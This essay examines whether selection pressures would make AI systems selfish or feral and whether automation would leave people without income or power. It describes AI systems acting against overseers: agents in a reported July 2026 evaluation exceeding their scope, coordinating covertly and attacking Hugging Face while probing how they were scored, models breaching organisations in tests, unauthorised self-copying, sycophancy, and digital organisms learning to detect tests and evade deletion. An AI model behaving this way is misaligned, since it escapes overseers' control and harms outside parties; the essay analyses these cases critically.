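The economist Tyler Cowen has complained that the argument comes without a formal model. Hendrycks does appeal to an equation by the population geneticist George Price. For traits that copies inherit unchanged, it says

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / average of w

Here z is how much of a trait an individual has, and w is the number of copies it leaves. Cov(w, z) is their covariance, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. The equation holds for any population, so it doesn't show whether selection will favour selfishness or kindness. Someone who predicts selfish AI has to give reasons to expect a positive covariance for selfishness.

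A toy example shows what those reasons would have to be about. Suppose half of all AI agents never break the law (z = 0), and half break it whenever it pays (z = 1). Each law-abiding agent leaves one copy, and each lawbreaking agent leaves 1.1, because it earns its users more. After one round the lawbreakers' share has risen from 50% to 52.4%. Now suppose that inspectors catch and delete a fifth of the lawbreaking agents before anyone copies them. The lawbreakers then leave only 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88 copies each on average, and their share falls to 46.8%. If g is the advantage that the selfish trait brings, and d is the chance that people notice it and delete the agent, the trait spreads when

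(1 − d) × (1 + g) > 1

With an advantage of 10%, the trait spreads as long as people catch fewer than about 9% of the agents that have it, and with an advantage of 100%, as long as they catch fewer than half. Nobody has measured the advantage (g) or the share caught (d) for real AI agents, but much of the disagreement between Hendrycks and his critics is about how large they are. He thinks competition makes g large and clever agents will keep d small. His critics point out that customers and companies dislike disobedient software, which would make g small or even negative.

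*Serious Games* has since explored how humans and AI might fit each of 13 established models from evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when their success depends on what others do. This partly answers Cowen, since the mathematics exists. But some of these models end in cooperation and others in conflict, so researchers still have to find out which one describes humans and AI.

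### Domesticated AI

In *The Selfish Machine?*, a reply to Hendrycks in *Philosophical Studies*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets the conditions for natural selection. But they object that the conditions are minimal and that processes can meet them to very different degrees. They borrow a framework from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations along several dimensions. These include how faithfully individuals copy themselves, whether small changes make small differences to success (which lets a population improve gradually), and whether success depends on an individual's own characteristics or on luck. Populations that score high on all the dimensions are textbook cases of Darwinian evolution. Empires, which grow and shrink but have no clear offspring, are marginal cases, and so are most computer viruses,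 which multiply but don't mutate.

AI development differs from the textbook cases of natural selection. Living things inherit mostly from their parents, but AI companies constantly borrow improvements from one another, so a system's traits can come from many lineages. The most important difference for Boudry and Friederich is that engineers choose their changes with some foresight. They argue that the more intelligent planning directs the process, the less we can infer about AI from creatures that evolved without it.

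Hendrycks cites Godfrey-Smith too, for the remark that artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology. The two uses are compatible because the same mathematics describes selection by a breeder and by a hard winter, even though they produce different animals. The argument about AI concerns the traits that selection produces.

Not all the features that make AI less Darwinian make it safer, though. Companies that borrow from each other can spread a harmful trait as fast as a useful one. Design also improves AI faster than lucky mutations would, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives this as one reason for alarm. So Boudry and Friederich's argument depends mainly on who directs the process and what they want from it.

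In Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry explains that an animal is domesticated when humans control its reproduction. Breeders have long killed dogs that attack people, or kept them from mating, and most dogs are friendly as a result. Competition to be chosen by breeders can therefore be ruthless and still produce friendly animals. Cats are only half domesticated, since most choose their own mates. The outcome also depends on what breeders want, and some bred pit bulls for aggression towards other animals.

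On this view, AI companies are breeding for obedience because customers and regulators want it. Boudry remarks that they have succeeded to the point of sycophancy, with models that flatter users and agree with them too readily. But sycophancy also supports Hendrycks's argument, since he had warned that rewarding the answers people like would produce systems that tell them what they want to hear. Developers bred the trait without intending to, and it wins models approval while harming users, though it is not an attempt to dominate anyone.

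### Parasites in the computer

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them. This is nearly the same as the distinction between domesticated and feral AI. They warn that evolvable AI may soon emerge from current research, and that it could become dangerous before it becomes very clever. The rabies virus, for comparison, has no brain but changes the behaviour of the mammals it infects in ways that help it spread.

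They turn to experiments in digital evolution to see what happens without a breeder. The ecologist Thomas Ray built one of the first, called Tierra, around 1990. He wrote a program of 80 instructions that only copied itself, and ran it in a simulated computer where copies competed for memory and processing time and sometimes mutated. Soon there were parasites, programs of 45 instructions that had lost the ability to copy themselves and ran a neighbour's copying code instead. Hosts then evolved that resisted the parasites, and later programs evolved that exploited the parasites, all without Ray designing any of them.

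Tierra is good evidence that copying, mutation and scarcity are enough to produce exploitation, even among programs too simple to have aims. It is weaker evidence about AI agents, which people copy because they are useful. In *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026), Cicala studied programs under pressure both to copy themselves and to solve tasks set by their environment. The tasks changed how the programs copied themselves, and the copying changed how they came to solve the tasks. If the same is true of far more complex systems, asking for useful work may redirect selection for copying but won't by itself stop it.

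In an older experiment, Charles Ofria, a computer scientist working with a system called Avida, tried to stop his digital organisms from evolving faster replication. The system tested each new mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while, then began to rise again. The organisms had evolved to recognise the test environment's inputs and stop replicating when they encountered them. In terms of the inequality, Ofria thought he had set d close to 100%, but selection lowered it. He eventually noticed the problem because he was also watching the main population.

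### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry answered Müller, Steels and Szathmáry in a letter to the journal. The letter condenses Boudry's essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which quotes the three at length and addresses their objections one at a time.

Their main objection to the comparison with livestock is that farmers bred cows for milk, meat or coat colour, none of which affects whether a cow can escape. Developers breed AI systems for intelligence, and humans control cows through superior intelligence. Boudry replies that developers have bred chess computers for decades, and these are now far stronger than any grandmaster but no harder to control. That is fair evidence that skill doesn't bring a drive to dominate. But a chess program can only choose moves, so it could not have escaped however well it played. An agent that can browse the web and run code has more ways to cause trouble, with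 or without such a drive.

The next objection is that AI systems have many breeders. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, and people with many different aims do. Companies may select for docility, but a platform may then select for whatever keeps users hooked, and a criminal for whatever gets past a filter. Boudry points out that dogs also had thousands of breeders, who produced great variety and no single dominant type. He adds that if a criminal breeds a harmful AI system, the harm comes from the criminal's purposes rather than from blind evolution.

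He is right about where the blame lies, and the remedy for criminals differs from the remedy for runaway evolution. But the filter example is still a difficulty for his argument. Suppose a spammer sends out a thousand variants of a message and reuses the ten that get through. The spammer chose the goal, but the filter selected for evasion, which its owners were trying to prevent. Repeating this process can produce messages that are better and better at evading the filter, even if the spammer doesn't understand how any of them work.

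Boudry and his opponents also disagree about how close current research comes to an ecosystem. The clearest test case is Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a coding agent that rewrites its own code to get better at programming. The system keeps an archive of earlier agents and picks parents for new versions from it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see techniques like this as moving gradually towards open-ended evolution. Boudry replies that people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents reproduce. The table compares this case with the others.

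| Case | Who controls copying | What differs between generations | What decides which variants spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | Breeders | Genes | Breeders' preferences |
| Commercial AI models | Companies, or anyone who holds an open-weight model | Design, data and training | Tests, customers and rivals |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A program its developers wrote | The agent's code | Coding tests that people chose |
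| Tierra | Nobody, within a closed simulation | Mutations in the code | Access to memory and processing time |
| Feral AI | Nobody | Any change that copies inherit | Finding computers and avoiding deletion |

Boudry has the stronger argument here, because the Darwin Gödel Machine automates the writing of variants but people still set the selection criteria. However, it produces more variants than anyone reads, which makes it more like Ofria's situation than dog breeding.

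In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) invoke the precautionary principle, which Boudry rejects as a guide, and defend two of their claims. One is that even careful breeding can go badly wrong, because as AI systems grow more complex, people can judge them only by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour miss rare failures. If a model fails disastrously in one task out of 10,000, a tester who tries 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. If a million users then each give the model one task, about 100 of those tasks will end in disaster.

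In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that dog breeders also judged by behaviour for thousands of years, knowing nothing about genes. But a dog with a hidden flaw bites one person, whereas a flaw in a model is in every copy from the day it is released. However, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tasks hardly affects how many copies people make, so selection neither removes it nor spreads it. The rare-failure argument therefore gives a good reason to worry about complex software in general, but little reason to expect it to become selfish.

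They also claim that AI systems that deceive people gain leverage over them and could use it to acquire further abilities, including replication with heritable changes, which would make uncontrolled evolution possible. Boudry denies that current models deceive in the relevant sense. A moth whose wings mimic something else leaves more offspring because the mimicry fools predators, but a chatbot's future doesn't depend on whether a particular lie succeeds. He thinks models trained on human writing produce deceptive text where a story would call for it. Companies also retrain models that mislead people, so deceit should, if anything, lower a model's chances of survival.

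That seems right about single conversations and less right about training. Developers reinforce behaviour that scores well, so if misleading answers score well and nobody notices, the next version will give more of them. This process selects patterns of behaviour rather than whole agents competing to survive, and it requires no desire on the model's part. Boudry also cites improving scores on alignment tests, which measure whether models behave as their developers intend. Successful domestication would raise those scores, but so would selection for recognising tests, and the scores alone can't show which has happened.

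### Where both sides agree

All of these writers think that feral AI would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich accept a conditional version of Hendrycks's conclusion: if very capable AI systems reproduced without supervision and competed to survive, those that resisted being switched off would tend to remain. Boudry expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases them on purpose, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

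Getting rid of them would be hard because selection favours whatever survives the attempt. An antibiotic that kills 99% of the bacteria leaves the 1% it couldn't kill, and the next generation descends from those. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect the same from any imperfect control over evolvable AI, so they want people to keep absolute, centralised control of its reproduction. Under the inequality, however, imperfect detection is enough if the trait burdens its bearer so that g is small. The inequality gives no such assurance for traits that help a system evade detection, because evasion lowers d itself.

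Boudry expects a long arms race to follow, like the one between malware and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a true catastrophe. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and that domesticated AI could help hunt down feral AI. A reader of his essay added that feral AI would start out with much of its training intact, just as feral dogs still wag their tails because they descend from animals that humans bred.

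Parasites mainly spare hosts they depend on. A fungus that can live on hardier hosts has wiped out dozens of frog species in recent decades. Feral AI would at first depend heavily on people, because they run the power stations and chip factories. According to *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, computers could succeed humans only if they could replicate completely without human help and steadily get better at it. Software that spreads across computers owned by people hasn't met that condition. It could still do enormous damage, but it would be damaging the infrastructure it runs on.

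The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports the stronger view that any efficient self-replicating system will sooner or later divert resources vital to human survival. Under the ecological model of competition, whether this happens would depend on how much each machine takes and how many machines there are. Selection, unlike the speed of redesign alone, is a reason to expect the number of machines to grow. It gives no reason to think this growth must stop before it harms people.

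### One organism instead of two rivals

Selection might also act on humans and AI together. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, by the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey, describes what this would require. In a major transition, things that once reproduced separately become parts of a larger unit that selection acts on as a whole. Complex cells arose this way when two microbes merged. Rob Brooks, in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), counts seven or eight such transitions in nearly 4 billion years.

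Rainey thinks the conditions for another are nearly in place. People and their AI devices would have to affect each other's success and keep adjusting to what they learn from each other. Children would also have to inherit the results, which could happen if parents copied the contents of their devices to their children's. Families with a better combination of person and machine would then leave more descendants, so selection would act on the combination. An AI system that harmed its human partner would reduce its own chances of being passed on.

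He has since developed the idea with Michael Hochberg in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), a proposal that the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* calls speculative. Their proposal usefully corrects Hendrycks by showing that selection need not set AI against humans. As a forecast, it has a timing problem, because selection among families takes many human generations and few people keep the same AI model for a year, let alone pass it on to their children. The outcome also isn't obviously good for people, since selection would favour the human-AI pairs that left more descendants, whether or not the humans were happy. And when the microbes merged, one became the mitochondrion, which has lost most of its genes and can no longer live on its own.

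### How near is feral AI?

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't act on the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone says how to measure it. To find out whether an AI system can "become a lineage", they propose checking every system, together with the software around it, for five properties: whether it can copy itself or start new instances; whether changes to its memory, instructions or code persist in later versions; whether something generates variation; whether rewards, markets or survival favour some variants; and whether it can act on the outside world. They would also make developers record which version came from which, and forbid agents to deploy themselves without supervision.

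They ask for measured thresholds, but most of the limits they propose are bans. Their list of five properties is still useful because writers often treat the first as if it were all five. An agent that makes perfect copies of itself is a serious security problem, but it doesn't evolve. An agent that rewrites its own memory doesn't evolve either if nobody copies the result.

Of these properties, researchers have tested copying most directly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, tests them in controlled environments on individual skills needed for self-replication. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put success rates on these tests at about 5% in 2023 and about 60% in 2025. The institute also judged that attempts at self-replication would be unlikely to succeed under real conditions, and it had seen no model try spontaneously. These results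 predate the much stronger models of 2026, so they probably understate what AI systems can do now.

Success rates on separate skills are also hard to turn into a forecast. Suppose copying takes four steps and each works 60% of the time, independently of the others, so all four work about 13% of the time. If people delete every copy after one attempt, 100 copies leave about 13 successors and the population dies out. If each copy gets ten attempts before anyone finds it, 100 copies leave about 130 successors and the population grows. The number of attempts depends on how alert the defenders are, which a closed test can't measure.

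Müller and colleagues cite more worrying experiments. In one, AI systems replicated themselves without being explicitly told to. In another, they made unauthorised copies by exploiting security flaws. Müller and colleagues grant that evolution did not produce these abilities, but they worry that the abilities would allow evolution to begin and are improving quickly.

The most serious incident so far happened outside such experiments. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR reported in its *Brief independent investigation*, published in August, that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how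 the evaluation scored them.

The incident is evidence against assuming that domesticated AI stays where its owners put it. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and according to OpenAI's incident report, the company found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A company that takes a week to discover this does not have absolute control of its agents. The incident also resembles Hendrycks's boat race more than Tierra, because pursuing a score led the agents to do something nobody had asked for.

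The agents acted on the outside world, which is the last of Rana and Singh's properties, and they coordinated on a large scale. But on the evidence that METR described, this was not evolution by natural selection, which would also have required inherited differences between agents that affected how many successors each one left. Hundreds of agents can join an attack without such differences.

The message board comes closest to an exception. If agents picked up tactics from one another, altered them, and passed on the ones that worked, the tactics were evolving, much as jokes and recipes do, and three days is long enough for that. To find out whether it happened, someone would have to trace which messages later agents reused and whether the more effective ones spread further, not just count messages. They would need the kind of lineage records that Rana and Singh want developers to keep.

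Such behaviour can also become heritable in a more ordinary way, through training. An evaluation normally doesn't change a model, but developers also train models on scored tasks. If a model raises its score by breaking the rules and the developers miss it, the next version will be more inclined to break them, and every copy of that version will inherit the inclination.

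## Would market competition leave humans without income or power?

Even a perfectly obedient machine will put people out of work if it can do their jobs for less than they can live on. In most economic models of this, the owners of the machines grow rich, but the effect on wages varies from model to model. If wages collapsed, people without property would need a government willing to tax the owners and share the money. In the most developed recent version of the replacement claim, governments would gradually lose their reasons to do that.

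### The wage ceiling

Suppose a machine can do what a person does in an hour, equally well, for $1. An employer who can get such a machine will not pay a person more than $1 for the hour, so someone who works an eight-hour day earns at most $8. If the machine's cost for the same work is $0.10, they earn at most $0.80.

The international line for extreme poverty is $3.00 per person per day, according to the World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025). It is the rounded median of the poverty lines that 23 low-income countries set for themselves, usually from the cost of basic food, clothing and shelter. A worker would have to earn 37.5 cents an hour to reach the line in an eight-hour day. With a wage ceiling of $1 an hour, they could keep themselves and one other person above it. With a ceiling of $0.10, they would earn at most 80 cents a day, too little to reach the line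 even alone.

According to the World Bank's *Poverty* page, 811 million people live on less than $3 a day in 2026, so the subsistence wage, the lowest pay on which a person can stay alive, must be below that line. The line uses 2021 prices, adjusted for differences between countries. The subsistence wage can also change, because cheap machines could make clothes and medicine cheaper while their use of land and electricity made food and heating more expensive.

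The ceiling applies only if the machine does the same job and employers can get as many machines as they want at that cost. A robot waiter doesn't do the same job for a diner who wants a human one. Besides electricity, c includes whatever the machine could have earned doing something else. Much of the disagreement among economists is about these two conditions.

### What happened to horses

Horses are the usual example of workers that machines first made more useful and later replaced. A horse can do more with a good carriage than without one. But the United States went from roughly 25 million horses and mules in the 1910s to about 3 million by 1960, a decline that could not have been predicted from the previous century of rising demand. A horse's wage was its feed and stabling. Once a tractor did the work for less, cutting the horse's pay could not keep it employed, because it still had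 to eat, and farmers stopped breeding replacements.

Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people can own the machines that replace them, so the gains need not all go to someone else. People can also vote to subsidize themselves. Their spending as consumers makes up about 70% of the US economy, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), whereas horses bought nothing. Horses' owners also decided how many foals were born, a power nobody has over people.

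These differences protect some people much better than others. Someone without savings has no property to fall back on, just as horses had none. Companies can also stay in business without the general public as customers, by selling chips, power stations and software to one another and to their owners. People without property would have to rely most on their vote for protection. The number of American horses has since recovered to more than six million, mainly because people enjoy riding them, which suggests that some people could also make a living because others like them.

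### What the economic models assume

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, published an early formal model in 2001. Its production equation is

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, such as factories and roads. The exponents measure how much each input affects output. Labour is the sum H + U, where H is human workers and U is machines intelligent enough to do the same work.

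While those machines cost too much to build, U is zero and the wage is α × Y / H. The wage rises whenever output grows faster than the population, and better computers help raise it. Once the machines are cheap enough, investors keep building them until an additional machine would earn only what it costs. Humans earn the same as a machine doing the same job, so wages then fall as fast as the price of computers. Hanson assumed this price halves every two years. At that rate, a wage of $20 an hour would fall below 37.5 cents in less than twelve years.

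In the meantime, output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years, based on numbers Hanson considered conservative. He also cited an extrapolation of past growth that put a similar speed-up around 2025, with large uncertainty. The speed-up didn't happen by then, though the model itself contains no date.

Changing one assumption reverses the result for wages. If people will always pay for some services that only humans can provide, perhaps because being served by a real person carries status, wages rise with the economy again. They can also keep rising if there are always some jobs in which humans have a large enough advantage over computers.

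Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh explored that second possibility in *AGI Scenarios* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do any work a human can). In their model, technology automates ever more complex tasks. If there are always enough tasks too complex to automate yet, wages may rise forever. If the complexity of the tasks humans can do is limited, wages collapse when automation reaches that limit. They may fall earlier if automation frees workers faster than the economy builds the capital to employ them elsewhere.

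We can't tell from past experience which case we are in, because wages rise at first in both. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz made a related point in 2018, which Kulveit and colleagues take up. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to more complex work. An AI system that can also do the more complex work would leave them no work to move to.

### Could machines have better things to do?

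A popular reply is that machines that are better at everything would still leave some work to humans. It relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade when each does the work for which it gives up least, even if one of them is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs the secretary, because every hour she spent typing would be an hour away from surgery. Benzell and Fradkin compare the argument to the question of whether humans might find something to trade with ants in their podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*

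Suppose an hour of computing can either do ten hours of a human's cleaning or design drugs worth $10. Using it for cleaning means giving up $10 of drugs, so replacing each human hour costs $1, which is the wage ceiling for cleaners. If people build so many computers that one more hour of drug design is worth only $1, the ceiling drops to $0.10, even though the machines are no better at cleaning. So the reply only works as long as computing power stays scarce, in the sense that another hour of it always has a valuable use.

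In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo assumes that computers can eventually do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. (Restrepo, an economist at Yale, discloses that he sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council.) He divides work into two kinds. Without more "bottleneck" work, such as producing food and energy, either the economy eventually stops growing or the price of that work rises without limit. The economy can keep growing without more "supplementary" work, which may include hospitality and live performance.

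Restrepo shows why comparative advantage doesn't reserve any bottleneck work for humans. If machines did half of the bottleneck work and humans did the other half, each new data centre would increase only the machines' half. Output would stall until someone used computers for the human half as well. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human, but it pays less than the cost of automating it, since otherwise someone would automate it.

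In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, long-run output is

Y = A × (Q + C)

Each worker earns the value of what the computing power needed to replace them could produce. If replacing an accountant would use computing power that could otherwise produce $40,000 a year, the accountant earns $40,000, however rich everyone else becomes. Labour's share of income is C / (Q + C), where Q is the economy's computing power and C is the computing power it would take to replace all human workers. If C is 100 units, labour's share is half when Q is also 100, and 1% when Q is 9,900.

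That end state is still far off by Restrepo's figures. He uses a 2023 estimate of 10^21 operations per second for the world's computing capacity, and puts a human brain at between 10^16 and 10^18. All the world's computers together would match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, in a world of eight billion people.

Restrepo shows that in this model total wages are at least as high as before AGI, because people could always set up a zone without AGI and work as before. An efficient economy would pay them at least what they could earn there. He grants that this result no longer holds if production also needs another scarce resource, such as land, since people in the zone would have to compete with the machines for it. Total income from everything except computing power, including rents, would still rise, but part of the gain would go to landowners, and a tenant could end up poorer.

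Wages adjust gradually if computing power is the limiting factor, as firms build more of it. But if the limit is know-how, a breakthrough can automate the last task that a profession does better than machines, and pay in that profession drops at once.

| Model | Crucial assumption | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Machines can do all human jobs and keep getting cheaper | They rise, then fall with the price of computers |
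| Hanson, variation | People keep paying for services that only humans can provide | They rise with the economy |
| *AGI Scenarios* | Human tasks have limited complexity, and machines come to do all of them | They collapse |
| *AGI Scenarios*, variation | There are always enough harder tasks | They may rise forever |
| Restrepo | Extra computing power never loses its value, and nothing else is scarce | In total they stay above the old level, but eventually stop rising |

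Wages can also be high while making up a tiny share of income. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, a forum post, makes this point about machines that can run the economy alone but still work somewhat better alongside people. One such case is Y = K + √(K × L), where Y is output, K is machines and L is labour. With one unit of labour and 100 units of machines, the wage is 5, about 4.5% of output. With 10,000 units of machines, the wage rises to 50 but is only 0.5% of output. So the falling labour share that nearly all these models predict doesn't by itself mean poverty.

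### People who own no capital

The gap between owners and everyone else is widest in Hanson's model. At his growth rates, the income of a family that keeps a fixed fraction of the world's capital grows about 90-fold in ten years, while a wage that halves every two years falls to a thirty-second of what it was. In the International Monetary Fund working paper *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018) assume that only capitalists and skilled workers save. They find that automation is good for growth and bad for equality across a range of models.

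Preventing destitution would take only a small share of such an economy's output. Paying $3 a day to all eight billion people would cost nearly $9 trillion a year, roughly a twentieth of what the world produces now and far less of what it would produce after a few of Hanson's doublings. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and distributing the returns. Whether this happened would depend on whether people without property could still get a government to collect the money.

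### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues think institutions might not keep serving people. They say institutions do so now for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences, so those in charge have to keep the population reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. They argue that this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, and that we overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

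Wages have made up around 60% of US output for over a century. If AI systems do the work, workers lose that income, and what ordinary people want to buy has less influence on what firms produce. Firms also hand decisions to AI, because waiting for human approval would make them slower than their rivals. This shift can start before AI is able to do the work. Students who expect AI to translate everything by the time they graduate won't train as translators, and the resulting shortage gives firms another reason to use AI.

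People could lose influence in relative or absolute terms. In the milder, relative case, they grow richer while the economy increasingly serves purposes other than theirs. In the severe, absolute case, AI systems outbid them for land and energy, much as in Moravec's free market, and suppliers stop producing what people need. According to the paper, this could plausibly end in extinction, though only if nobody sets aside enough for people to live on.

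Culture depends on people because ideas have so far spread through human minds. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems that write, recommend and read most texts would remove that limit. The paper's example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that emerged in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and these texts ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies now adopt the persona after a few lines of prompting. The example is interesting but weak, because Sydney spread through people who found it fascinating.

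States depend on their citizens for taxes and for police and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on AI profits to oil states, whose rulers can pay off the elite and the army without asking much of other citizens. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would also remove the need for willing soldiers. Norway is an exception among oil states, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners in rich countries do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Democratic institutions can evidently outlast a government's need for its citizens' labour. But people still staff Norway's ministries and police, and no existing country shows what would happen if they didn't.

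The paper argues that influence between the economy, the state and culture can do harm as easily as good, so a healthy state can't be relied on to rein in the economy, or a healthy culture to rein in the state. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits to shape both laws and public attitudes. Attempts to repair one system can also overload another. If a government supports people who have lost their jobs, they have income again, but they now depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. This makes good government more important and harder to enforce.

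This is the paper's answer to the objection that people would notice and stop the process. It explains why stopping would be hard, but the paper also assumes that the links between systems are neutral, so they could also help people resist. Alarmed voters could tax AI companies, leaving the companies less money for lobbying and making further taxes easier to pass. The outcome depends on how much leverage people have when they start to resist, so acting early would matter a lot. The paper proposes ways to notice in time, such as tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, but it says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

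*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while humans lose power. A defender can reply that progress only has to continue until machines can do most work cheaply. However, mass unemployment or a serious accident could lead governments to restrict AI while they still depend on human workers, and the scenario would then stop halfway.

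### Instrumental succession

In *Instrumental succession*, Preston Estep (2026) describes a similar transfer of control inside the companies that build AI. He starts from instrumental convergence, an older theory that an AI with almost any fixed goal would protect itself, improve itself and gather resources, because doing so would help it achieve that goal. Estep objects that today's language models have no fixed goal of their own and serve whatever purposes their users bring.

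But developers already do most of what the theory predicted the models would do for themselves. They protect the models from theft and copying, improve them, and raise money for chips and electricity, because competition rewards all of this. Estep expects developers to delegate this work increasingly to AI, until AI systems have taken on the developers' dispositions as well as their tasks. He compares this to a car whose autopilot learns from the human driver and gradually takes over, until her steering wheel no longer does anything.

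Estep's main evidence is that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. This shows how quickly AI can take over work. Engineers still direct and review that work, though, and guarding a company's servers against intruders doesn't give an AI system a tendency to resist the company. Estep asserts that AI systems will acquire the tendencies that go with their tasks, but doesn't show how. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require this, since people can lose influence to systems that have no dispositions of their own.

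He also recommends an unusual remedy, in which humans merge with AI and the major AI systems merge into one global system, ending the competition between them. He argues that a system without rivals would have little reason to keep expanding. If he is wrong, no other AI system would be left to restrain it. He also advises against unnecessary barriers to communication between AI systems. The unauthorised message board that OpenAI's agents shared in July, when they attacked Hugging Face, is a good reason to keep some of those barriers.

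### Can a developer stop alone?

All these scenarios depend on premise 4, that whoever stops loses to those who carry on. Anthropic came close to writing this premise into its policy in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

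However, companies did pause training that summer. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and its post *Path to Astra* says it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

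So premise 4 is false if taken literally, because a developer can stop on its own for weeks. OpenAI also didn't visibly lose its position as a result of the first pause. It began to roll out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and the model went to the top of Epoch AI's index. Rivals did carry on during the September pause, as the premise implies, and Google announced its new Gemini model on 30 September.

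But the companies were holding back systems that had misbehaved. A developer whose model breaks into other people's computers risks lawsuits and investigations, so pausing can be in the developer's own interest, much as giving up germ weapons was in America's. Developers have no such reason to hold back a model that does an accountant's job cheaply and obediently. The wage argument and gradual disempowerment are about models of this second kind, and the pauses of 2026 are weak evidence of whether anyone would hold those models back.

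Some AI company leaders also seem to think that a longer slowdown would have to be collective. On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed on its own only to the outside evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that no industry-wide slowdown was necessary. On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary accord at the White House covering internal controls and outside auditors. President Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

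The clearest case since then is Anthropic's delay of its next training run by at least six weeks, announced nine months after it gave up its promise to pause. The lead in this industry changes hands so often that the delay is a real concession, but it is very little time for an accountant to learn another trade or for a parliament to design a tax on computing power.

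## Could the competition kill billions of people?

People can lose their jobs, their income and their say in government and still live to old age. A forecast of mass death therefore needs assumptions beyond the replacement claim, and these depend on how people would die. Humans could fight a war with one another over AI, machines could take so much land and energy that people starve, or machines could kill people on purpose.

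Other writers divide the dangers differently. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad paths to catastrophe, in which people either turn very powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, lists machines with the wrong goals, instability between states, and misuse by malicious actors. Misuse could kill a great many people, but that danger exists whether or not machines ever replace anyone, since a terrorist who builds a weapon with an AI's help isn't competing with the AI.

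### What each kind of disaster would require

A war over AI could start because armed people believe the replacement claim, even if it is false, or believe that a rival is about to gain a lead they could never make up. A side that expects to be helpless in ten years has a reason to attack while it can still win. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a report by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a milder version of this, in which countries use sabotage and deterrence to slow AI development. Sabotage is a long way from a war that kills billions. It would lead to one only if someone answered it with force and the fighting drew in states that already have large arsenals before anyone could stop it.

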